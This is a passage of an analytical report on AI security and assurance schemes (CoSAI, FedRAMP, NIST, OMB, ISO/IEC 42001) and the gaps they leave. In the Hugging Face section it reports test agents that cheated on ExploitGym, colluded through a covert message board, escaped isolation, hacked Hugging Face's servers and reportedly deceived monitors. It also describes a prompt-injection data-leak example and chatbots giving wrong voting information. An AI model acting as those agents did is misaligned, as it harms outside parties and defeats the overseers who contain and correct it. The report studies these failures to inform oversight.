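Like HITRUST, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is trying to decide who is responsible for what in an AI system. CoSAI, an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS, approved its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* on 26 May 2026. The framework divides an AI system into five layers: the business that uses it, its information, the application, the platform and the model. Each component should have exactly one accountable party.

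CoSAI adopted this rule because companies tend to blame each other when something goes wrong. It gives the example of a customer-service chatbot connected to a database of personal information. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the chatbot's safeguards and extract the data. CoSAI divides the accountability among four parties:

- The model provider is accountable for how susceptible the model is to prompt injection, and for describing its known weaknesses in the model card.
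- The platform provider is accountable for keeping its customers' systems separate, which limits the damage.
- The application developer is accountable for checking inputs and for controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data.
- The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and responding to the incident.

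CoSAI's approach is more useful after an incident than HITRUST's types. HITRUST labels logging as shared between the vendor and its host, but does not specify where the host's part ends. CoSAI would break logging into components until each had one owner. In the example of the summarising tool, CoSAI would also make the clinic responsible for a part, because the clinic deploys the tool and decides which records it can read. The vendor's HITRUST assessment does not cover those decisions.

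CoSAI also deals more directly with model changes, and expects model providers to publish and maintain information on model versions and vulnerabilities. In discussing American guidance on AI in healthcare, it warns that organisations can't tell who validates a model change unless somebody has assigned the job.

The rule of one accountable party is hard to apply. When an AI agent uses a tool, such as a program that sends email, CoSAI gives the company that supplies the agent software "primary" responsibility for safety controls and the application developer "supporting" responsibility. The two companies would still have to agree on what each of these covers. Courts may also ignore the division. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot had misdescribed the airline's policy on bereavement fares, and the customer did not need to find out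 who made the model.

CoSAI's framework lists the kinds of evidence that each party should be able to produce, but CoSAI does not certify companies or score their evidence. It describes its work as a complement to schemes that set controls, so a vendor could use the framework to divide responsibilities with its model provider and then have its own share assessed under HITRUST.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes cloud security guidance, gives auditors more detailed guidance. Its AI Controls Matrix lists controls for AI systems, and version 1.1 includes auditing guidelines for particular roles. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* defines a model provider as a company that develops, trains and distributes the models others build on. It directs auditors to examine how the company governs its models, controls its training data, develops software securely,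 and manages each model over its lifetime.

Separate guidelines suit AI well because model companies and application companies need quite different tests. HITRUST gives both the same list of up to 44 requirements, then works out which ones the application company can inherit. The Alliance has separate guidelines for each role, so an auditor at a model company knows from the start to look at training data and how the company retires or replaces a model.

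An audit of the model provider under the Alliance's guidelines could give the health-software vendor some of the information missing from an inherited score, especially about new versions. But the vendor could not request the result through HITRUST's software, which accepts only HITRUST assessments. It would have to obtain the auditor's report, find the relevant tests and persuade its own assessor that they were good enough.

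## FedRAMP: inherited controls when the US government buys AI services

Federal agencies in the United States also inherit controls from their suppliers. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has checked the security of cloud services for about 15 years, so that each agency does not have to repeat the work, and it now certifies AI services such as ChatGPT. The certification covers the supplier's service, but FedRAMP tells agencies that one of their own officials must still accept the risk of how they use it, including the data they send and the settings they choose.

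The traditional process, Rev5, uses SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A cloud company had to compile evidence that could run to thousands of pages, hire an outside assessor and find an agency willing to sponsor it, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026).

### How an agency inherits a control

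A common control is one that several systems can inherit. An agency may have one set of guards and one login service for all its computer systems, and it needs to document and test them only once. FedRAMP extends the idea to safeguards that an outside cloud company operates.

Under Rev5, the cloud company supplies a customer responsibility matrix, FedRAMP's version of the shared responsibility matrix. The agency uses it to work out which controls it must operate itself. FedRAMP's *Agency Responsibilities* requires the agency's security plan to address every control the agency has selected, as either implemented by the agency or inherited from the cloud company. No score passes from supplier to customer, and nobody has to agree on percentages as they do under HITRUST.

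The agency then decides whether to issue an authorisation to operate, a senior official's formal acceptance of the risk of running a system. The authorisation covers the agency's own system, of which the cloud service is only one part.

Many people misunderstood this division. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that "far too many people" took a "FedRAMP authorization" to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk. FedRAMP now calls its own decision a certification. It has also replaced its three impact levels with four classes, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) matches to the old names:

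| Class | Old level |
|---|---|
| A | None (a new, temporary class for companies working towards a higher one) |
| B | Low |
| C | Moderate |
| D | High |

The FedRAMP Authorization Act (reproduced by CustomsMobile) requires agencies to presume that the security evidence for a certified service is adequate. FedRAMP (2026) forbids an agency to demand more from the supplier unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. Without such a rule, every agency might send a supplier a different questionnaire.

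The presumption is only as reliable as FedRAMP's review. Dudley and Burke (2026) reported in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit.” They Approved It Anyway* that in 2024 government reviewers complained of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" for one of Microsoft's biggest cloud products. Microsoft had not fully explained how it protects data moving between servers, and the reviewers could not vouch for the product's security, but FedRAMP approved it. Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency computer scientist, called the result "security theater". An agency that relies on this product inherits its controls even though the reviewers' questions about its security were not answered.

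### A faster route, with priority for AI

In March 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that runs FedRAMP, announced a new process called 20x. Under 20x, a cloud company demonstrates its security through "key security indicators", which describe results it should achieve, and supports them with automated evidence where it can. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that the company continually checks its use of outside products against their makers' guidance. FedRAMP links the indicators to SP 800-53 controls, so 20x changes the evidence companies provide more than the security subjects they must address.

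A company using 20x doesn't need a sponsor. Nicole Thompson, FedRAMP's security director, said at an industry event that sponsorship had been a barrier for many companies, especially those without much capital. She also said that 20x could replace yearly assessments with near-real-time reports. Agencies would then have more recent evidence than most certificates provide.

Rev5's sponsored route did have a benefit, because at least one agency had examined a service for its own purposes before FedRAMP certified it. A 20x service can reach the market before any agency has done so. As of May 2026, most agencies had not yet reviewed a 20x package, according to FedTech.

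In August 2025 FedRAMP began to give priority to chatbots and similar AI services that federal staff would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) set five conditions:

- The service has business features such as single sign-on and role-based access.
- The supplier keeps customers' data separate and protected.
- At least five large agencies want the service, or the government's council of chief information officers recommends it.
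- Agencies can buy it through GSA's main purchasing scheme.
- The supplier can meet the 20x requirements within two months.

None of these concerns the accuracy of the answers.

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list. OpenAI planned to earn the Low level by early November 2025, but the government shut down for six weeks that autumn. FedRAMP's listing for OpenAI gives the certification date as 9 January 2026. Being on the list also helped OpenAI reach the next level, Moderate, because FedRAMP opened its pilot for that level to prioritised AI services, according to its recap of the pilot (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets programmers build on its models, had reached Moderate.

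### Which AI services agencies can use

FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* gives the position in November 2026:

| Company | Service | Position under 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Enterprise and API Platform | Class C |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Class C, from the pilot |
| Google | Gemini for Government | Class B, from the pilot |
| Anthropic | Some products | Has begun the process |

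Perplexity has the first full Class C certification under the 2026 rules. OpenAI and Google earned theirs in the pilot, before FedRAMP had settled those rules. Since 21 October, FedRAMP's public Marketplace has marked pilot certifications so agencies can tell them from full certifications. No service has a Class D certification under 20x, and in October FedRAMP was still consulting on a pilot for it.

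Microsoft and Amazon matter mostly because they host other companies' models. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no FedRAMP authorisation of their own, and FedScoop described them as somewhat dependent on cloud companies that did, such as Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI still offers agencies ChatGPT Gov and Amazon's government cloud for sensitive work. An agency may therefore be able to use one company's models under either the model provider's certification or the host's, and the two may cover different features and leave the agency with different duties.

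Agencies can now look up some of this in the "Third-Party Resources" tab that FedRAMP added to each Marketplace listing on 2 November, according to its record of changes (2026). The tab lists the outside products and services within the scope of a service's assessment, shows how the supplier uses each one, and separates those FedRAMP has certified from those it has not.

The listings are less useful for finding out how many agencies use a service. OpenAI's listing showed one agency authorisation. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely, but that it lacks the data to show this.

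The certified version of a product may also differ from the ordinary one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* explains that agencies using the API must send every request to a separate government address. They can use OpenAI's flagship GPT models there, but not its specialised models for images, speech or life science. When ChatGPT for FedRAMP searches the web, it uses stored copies of pages, so the results may be out of date.

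### An example: a housing agency

Suppose a federal agency wants a language model to read applications for rental assistance and recommend which to approve, with a caseworker making the final decision. The agency would use the model through a cloud company's Class C service.

FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* warns agencies not to begin by copying the supplier's controls. The housing agency should first define the task, the users, the information involved and any prohibited uses. It then judges how much harm a loss of that information could cause and selects controls to match. Only after that should it compare services. The work might divide as follows:

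| Subject | What the agency inherits | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and machines | The cloud company's guards, maintenance and security updates | Read the evidence and watch for changes |
| Accounts | The service's sign-in and access features | Connect its own login system and decide who may use the model |
| Logs | The service's recording of events | Send the logs to its own monitoring system and check that they arrive |
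| Applicants' data | Encryption and separation from other customers | Decide what to send, how long to keep it and who may share it |
| Incidents | The cloud company's detection and response | Train staff and rehearse its own response |
| The model | Secure hosting, if the model is inside the certified boundary | Confirm that it is, and find out whether its recommendations are any good |

The agency has something left to do in every row, although in the first row it is mostly reading. The cloud company's logs, however good, protect nobody unless the agency connects them to the system its security staff watch.

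The boundary could also affect the design. If the agency used OpenAI's certified API, it would have to find a speech model elsewhere to transcribe interviews with applicants, because OpenAI's is not yet available through that API. If caseworkers used the certified ChatGPT to look up local rents, the stored pages might contain last year's figures. Restricting searches to stored pages may be sensible for security, but it could make a recommendation less accurate.

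Inherited controls provide the least assurance about the model itself. The certification covers how the cloud company protects the service and the data in it. If another company made the model, the host can't vouch for the training data, as with Amazon Bedrock. Under FedRAMP's rules, agencies "should" consider the outside resources a service uses, but "must" complete their own authorisation.

Suppliers can add new models to a certified service. In April OpenAI advertised GPT-5.5 as its most powerful model for agencies. By August agencies could use GPT-5.6 through the same certified offering (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*), weeks after one of the new models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack. The housing agency would need to repeat any tests it had run on the older model. FedRAMP recommends, but does not require, that agencies review each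 of a supplier's regular reports for changes that affect their risk.

### NIST's unfinished controls for AI

SP 800-53 applies to all kinds of computer systems, and NIST is adapting it to AI through *control overlays*. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with guidance, made by tailoring a standard baseline to a particular use.

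The project now has the grander name of NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, or COSIS. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal departments to write "super intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence", and NIST renamed the project in October. Its subject is still ordinary AI. It plans overlays for five uses:

- **Generative AI:** an organisation uses or adapts an assistant or a large language model. The housing agency's tool would belong here.
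- **Predictive AI:** an organisation uses a predictive model, or fine-tunes one on its own data.
- **Single agents:** an organisation uses one AI agent.
- **Multiple agents:** several agents work together.
- **Developers:** a company builds the AI itself. NIST (2025) suggests mapping SP 800-53 to its existing guidance on secure development and on the misuse of powerful models.

The overlays cover parts of an AI system that a general assessor might overlook, such as training and test data, model parameters and configuration settings. They would help the housing agency ask better questions about where its model came from.

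NIST's work on the overlays has been slow. It aimed to issue a public draft of the first one early in the 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025, but in January 2026 it released only an annotated outline. NIST (2026) describes the outline as the proposed content of two documents, a general overview and the overlay for predictive AI. When NIST updated the project's page in October 2026, the outline was still the only overlay text there. The page had only descriptions of the planned work for generative AI and agents, so agencies were buying chatbots before they had any AI-specific federal controls to assess them against.

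The finished overlays would bind a cloud company only if FedRAMP or an agency adopted them, because NIST lets organisations use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like. The overlays also focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and a model might wrongly recommend refusing a family's application without compromising any of the three.

### Separate rules for high-impact AI

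The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, addresses cloud security and AI risk in separate memos. M-24-15 covers FedRAMP, while M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 2025), covers agencies' use of AI.

M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. As ML Strategies (2025) summarises the definition, this is AI whose output serves as the basis for decisions about matters such as civil rights, health and safety, or access to housing, credit and employment. The housing agency's tool fits easily. The agency would have to do several things that FedRAMP does not ask of it:

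- Test the model before using it, and check that it works for this task.
- Assess the effects on the people whose applications it reads.
- Monitor the quality of its recommendations as well as the security of the service.
- Train caseworkers, and give them the power to intervene.
- Offer applicants a way to appeal.
- Stop using the model if it performs badly, until the agency has fixed the problem.

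Most of these duties depend on how the agency uses the AI, so the agency can't inherit them, just as HITRUST's customers can't inherit red teaming. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, OMB's companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22, requires contracts that let agencies regularly monitor a system's performance and risks. FedRAMP's limit on extra demands presumably doesn't prevent such terms, since it concerns security evidence.

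The rules have survived a change of government. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both the Biden and the Trump memos to the same decade of work by campaigners, companies and academics. The Trump memo, M-25-21, merged the Biden memo's separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. The article, published in March 2026, still describes minimum practices that agencies must have in place before they use AI. OMB does not appear to have withdrawn M-25-21 since then, but agencies should check, because September's executive order may lead to new versions of federal AI policy.

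The weak point is that agencies apply these rules to themselves, and no outside assessor confirms that their tests were adequate. The housing agency might also argue that its tool only advises and that the caseworker's judgement is the real basis for each decision. The tool might then not count as high-impact, even if busy caseworkers almost always accept its recommendations. Agencies can also grant waivers. They must report these to OMB and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, so outsiders have some chance to object.

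The distinction matters in the dispute over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* reports that the Department of Agriculture is sponsoring xAI's bid for authorisation at the High level, which involves more than 400 controls and could take a couple of years. More than 30 civic groups want the government to bar Grok because it has produced racist, false and sexually exploitative content. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, thinks approval would undermine public trust in the government's use of AI.

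xAI could meet every one of the controls without answering these objections. The civic groups sent their letter to OMB, which was the right place for it, because FedRAMP does not assess whether a chatbot tells the truth.

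## Harm without a human attacker: the Hugging Face break-in and wrong voting answers

Two events in 2026 show how an AI system can cause harm when no human is attacking it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. In October, researchers found that popular chatbots were giving American voters wrong or outdated instructions. Better security could probably have prevented the break-in but would have done very little about the chatbots' answers.

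### How a test turned into a break-in

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI agent can attack software. In each task, the agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. To see the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

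Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which they had not planned. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of those agents later attacked Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest appear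 to have been copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The main events, from the investigators' account and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), were:

- **10 July:** An agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed on the internet.
- **11 July:** Agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.
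- **12 July:** Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment. The investigators do not know why.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face locked out the rest.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in.
- **19–20 July:** OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems and traced the break-in to its agents.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

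Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. The company later found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test. The damage was modest given that the agents had gained administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers.

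### What the agents were after

Investigators can only infer an AI agent's motive from its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI (2026) first concluded that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test and had taken answers from Hugging Face's database.

Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags, but expected the scoring system to reject flags obtained in the wrong way. But OpenAI's version of the test never checked the method, so they could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

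Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Some agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

One weakness of these findings is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts because they were so long. They did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though the investigators say they disclosed any important removals.

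In its August account, OpenAI attributed the incident to four habits: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced it. The company called the incident a "warning shot", paused some training, and began teaching its models to stop when a task is broken.

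### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026).

Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. He wants a judge to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation.

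He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and the figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. In one alleged case, from 20 September, an agent escaped its test environment after OpenAI had tightened security. OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until people stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

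OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the company denies stonewalling the state's investigators. No court has ruled on the claims. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the case might produce a fuller account of what happened, because OpenAI would have to hand over evidence.

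### What the two companies' audits covered

Both companies had security credentials when the attack took place. OpenAI's public list, *Product compliance status* (2026), which it updated on 28 July, includes eight business products, most of them covered by a SOC 2 Type 2 report and by ISO certificates for security and privacy. It also includes two government versions with FedRAMP certification, but no research or testing systems.

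The SOC 2 report's scope was a bigger problem than its dates. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest report covers the year to 30 June 2026, which ended a week before the tests began. That year included 26 June, when agents gained administrator access to the internal server they were using for messages. But the server supported research and the report covers products, so the auditor had no reason to examine the server unless it shared controls with the products.

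By October OpenAI also listed ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, for its products and models. This credential was not on the July list, and OpenAI's *Security & privacy* gives no date for it.

Hugging Face described itself as SOC 2 Type 2 certified and compliant with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, on its *Security* page and, in the week after it announced the break-in, on its *Storage Buckets* page. *Storage Buckets* describes a storage service built on the same infrastructure as the rest of the platform, so the attacked systems are more likely to have been in scope for SOC 2 than OpenAI's were. However, a SOC 2 auditor checks that a company looks for flaws and fixes them, and nobody had yet found the flaws that the agents used.

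Neither company listed a HITRUST certificate. HITRUST certifies only working AI systems, so the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, would probably not have qualified. HITRUST's AI requirements are still useful for assessing the break-in, because several address weaknesses that contributed to it.

| HITRUST's requirement | What it could have helped with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
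| Give a model only the access it needs | The shared server, which gave agents a route to one another and to the internet | What the model tends to do when it finds more access |
| Record inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious changes | The agents' messages, which began in May | How worrying a given kind of behaviour is |
| Model how an attacker might exploit the system | The chance that the model itself would be the attacker | How dangerous the model's abilities are |
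| Run security tests before deployment | Flaws in the test environment | Whether a test of hacking ability is too risky to run |
| Let humans intervene | Stopping the agents | When people should stop them |

HITRUST's treatment of excessive agency comes closest to covering this event, but it concerns the power a company gives its AI system. OpenAI had given these agents very little power, and they obtained the rest themselves. A reviewer who compared the agents' official permissions with their task would have found little to criticise.

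### The case for calling it a security failure

A fair objection is that a test environment that lets its contents out has failed at security and needs better security. Bonta's complaint supports this reading. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to "adequately secure and monitor" its tests. In Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, he describes the suit as being about OpenAI's failure to keep its models secure.

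OpenAI reports that it had software that monitors agents' chains of thought but had not applied it to these tests. It calculates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An internal team had also noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July problems did not know how significant those findings were. Proper monitoring, isolation and escalation might well have prevented the attack, and a thorough security assessor would check for all three.

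But OpenAI had already tried a security fix. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the internal server and caused an outage. The security team blocked a known route to administrator access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which erased the messages. OpenAI then resumed testing, and by 8 July agents were online again with a new message board. The team had repaired the server without understanding how the agents were behaving, and the new agents faced the same impossible tasks.

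After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. The rate of such attacks could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT, so the tendency depends heavily on how the company sets up the model. An assessor could use the result to judge how strong the containment had to be. Without it, an assessor could confirm that OpenAI had isolated the agents, but not that the isolation was strong enough to hold agents that would spend days looking for a way out.

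The complaint also concerns the models' conduct. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Bonta as accusing OpenAI of developing models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive those monitoring them. Stronger isolation would limit the damage such a model can do inside a laboratory but would not make the model fit for customers to use.

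### Wrong answers about voting

The second event was a test of chatbots and involved no break-in. Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, ran the test before the American midterm elections in November for Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that studies democracy. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports the results. The researchers put real voters' questions to seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and three from Google (Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews). The questions covered candidates, their policies and controversies, who was likely to win, and how to vote.

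In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. The rate depended more on the product than on the question:

| Product | Wrong or outdated answers on voting |
|---|---|
| Claude | 1 in 3 |
| Copilot | 1 in 4 |
| ChatGPT | 1 in 10 |
| All seven products | 13.9% |

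If every product answered the same number of questions, the other four would have averaged about 7%.

In one error that NPR saw, Claude was asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district and gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. A voter who trusted the answer might have registered too late.

Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections and was still testing them. Anthropic pointed out that the researchers had run part of the test through its API, the interface for programmers, where some of Claude's main safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had compared Claude's API and web answers in a separate study and found similar results.

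Even if Anthropic is right, its reply should concern anyone who builds on its models. A voter-information tool built with the same interface might also lack those safeguards, and the company that made it would need to test the answers itself.

In a second test, Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of eight chatbots' answers about the elections, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, which summarises a Japan Times article. This is worse than the first test's result, although the two figures are not directly comparable because Forum AI's covers election questions of every kind and counts any error. But Forum AI also found more errors in answers about voting procedures than in answers about candidates.

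### How every control could have worked

Suppose the provider of the chatbot in the Michigan example met all 44 of HITRUST's AI requirements. Encryption protected the voter's question on its way to the model. Only authorised staff could change the model, and nobody had tampered with its training data. The chatbot could only reply, so it had no excessive power. The system logged the question and the answer. The output filter let the answer through because a wrong date looks like a right one, and the voter still missed the deadline.

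HITRUST lists confabulation as a threat, but the chatbot's provider, like the vendor of the patient-summary tool, could have filters and logs in place and still not know how often the chatbot's answers are wrong.

A SOC 2 report would not necessarily help either. OpenAI's report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, but not processing integrity, the only one of the five SOC 2 topics concerned with whether a system processes information accurately. Even an audit that included processing integrity would not normally check whether a chatbot's statements about Michigan were true.

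Some wrong or slanted answers do result from deliberate effort. Campaigns now write web pages designed for chatbots to find and repeat. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told NPR that an answer about a candidate may reflect "who worked hardest to get into it". This resembles poisoning, one of the threats HITRUST lists, but no one breaks in or alters anyone's data. A campaign is entitled to publish a flattering page about its candidate, and a security team would have no obvious reason to block it.

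### Questions that a security assessment leaves out

The model's own behaviour is the biggest omission in the Hugging Face case. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to answer several questions after such an incident, including whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Wijk and colleagues had to leave all three out of their investigation, so outsiders still depend on OpenAI for the answers. Before any incident, a buyer could ask a simpler question, such as what the model does when it cannot complete a task honestly.

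The voting test shows that outsiders can measure accuracy in use. But one product's accuracy is weak evidence of another's, so a county that wanted a chatbot for its election website would need to test that chatbot with questions about the county's own deadlines.

An average can also hide unfairness. If a chatbot gave wrong answers 5% of the time in English and 30% in Spanish, and one question in ten was in Spanish, its overall error rate would be only 7.5%. The researchers did find one uneven pattern, in which the chatbots tended to cite less trustworthy sources when asked about accusations by candidates' opponents. Fairness is among the subjects HITRUST excludes from its certificate.

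Many of the people affected have no contract with the company that holds the certificate. OpenAI stated in August that the events had not affected its customers' data or its products. Its SOC 2 report is meant to give that kind of assurance, but the victim was Hugging Face. In Forum AI's test, Claude confused Don Davis, a congressman from North Carolina, with someone else and described him as a former school superintendent. That answer could harm Davis even if he has never used Claude.

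Someone also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI decided to run its models with fewer safeguards, and to resume testing after the July outage, while Hugging Face bore much of the risk without being asked. HITRUST leaves such decisions to the organisation it certifies. A chatbot company could likewise decide that it is acceptable to mislead 5.9% of people who ask how to vote, or it could send everyone who asks to their election office's website.

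## ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1: certificates that reach beyond security

Two newer certificates cover some of the harms that HITRUST leaves out. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, certifies how an organisation manages its AI. AIUC-1, which the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025, certifies individual AI agents after thousands of tests of their behaviour.

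An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a process for considering harm, but not how often its AI causes harm. AIUC-1 comes closer to measuring this, but its test results support a narrower claim than the number of tests suggests, and the company that runs the tests also sells insurance to the companies that pass.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines that an organisation uses to run some part of its work. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, and ISO/IEC 42001 does the same for AI. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to an organisation rather than a model, and covers the AI activities that the organisation puts in scope.

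ISO/IEC 42001 requires two assessments. In the AI risk assessment, the organisation identifies what could stop it from meeting its objectives for AI, and estimates how likely and how serious each problem is. In the AI system impact assessment, it considers the consequences for individuals, groups and society, including those of foreseeable misuse. The organisation must take the results of the impact assessment into account in its risk assessment.

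The patient-summary vendor's risk assessment might list a fine for leaking records or the loss of a large customer. The impact assessment would have to cover the effect on a patient whose allergy the summary leaves out. This is close to the list of hazards that Khlaaf wants, and it includes issues that HITRUST's certificate excludes. But the vendor does the assessment and decides how much risk to accept, and the standard sets no limit on missed allergies.

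An annex to the standard lists 38 controls in nine areas:

| Area | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Write an AI policy and review it |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Assign roles, give staff a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Record the data, tools, computers and people that a system depends on |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and on society |
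| System life cycle | 9 | Test the system before deployment, monitor it, keep logs |
| Data | 5 | Check the quality and origin of data |
| Information for others | 4 | Tell users how the system works and report incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Keep to the intended use |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between the companies involved |

The organisation compares its safeguards with this list and writes a *statement of applicability*, which records the controls it uses, the ones it leaves out and its reasons. The vendor might leave out some data controls because it did not train its model. That could be reasonable, but a clinic that sees only the certificate would not know, so it should ask for the statement too.

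A certification body first reviews the organisation's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years. The certification body returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which is shorter and does not have to cover the whole system. It repeats the full audit before the certificate expires.

### AWS's audit with "no findings"

AWS announced in November 2024 that it was the first major cloud company with an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate covered Bedrock, Amazon Q Business (an assistant), Textract (which extracts text from scanned documents) and Transcribe (which turns speech into text). A year later AWS passed its first surveillance audit "with no findings", according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*.

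A finding is an auditor's record that an organisation has departed from the standard or from its own rules, so the absence of findings means the auditors saw no departure in the parts of the system they examined. A company that wrote its policies to win a certificate and then forgot about them would probably have had some findings a year later.

The result does not rate any of the four services, though. Suppose Transcribe made twice as many mistakes with Glaswegian speakers as with Londoners. An auditor would check that AWS had considered such differences, set targets, tested the service and acted on the results. If AWS had judged the difference acceptable and recorded its reasons, the auditor might have nothing to report, but a Glasgow hospital that wanted to transcribe consultations would still need to know the error rate for Glaswegian speakers.

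The result also covers only AWS's work, not that of the other developers whose models Bedrock offers.

### HITRUST's criticism and the reply

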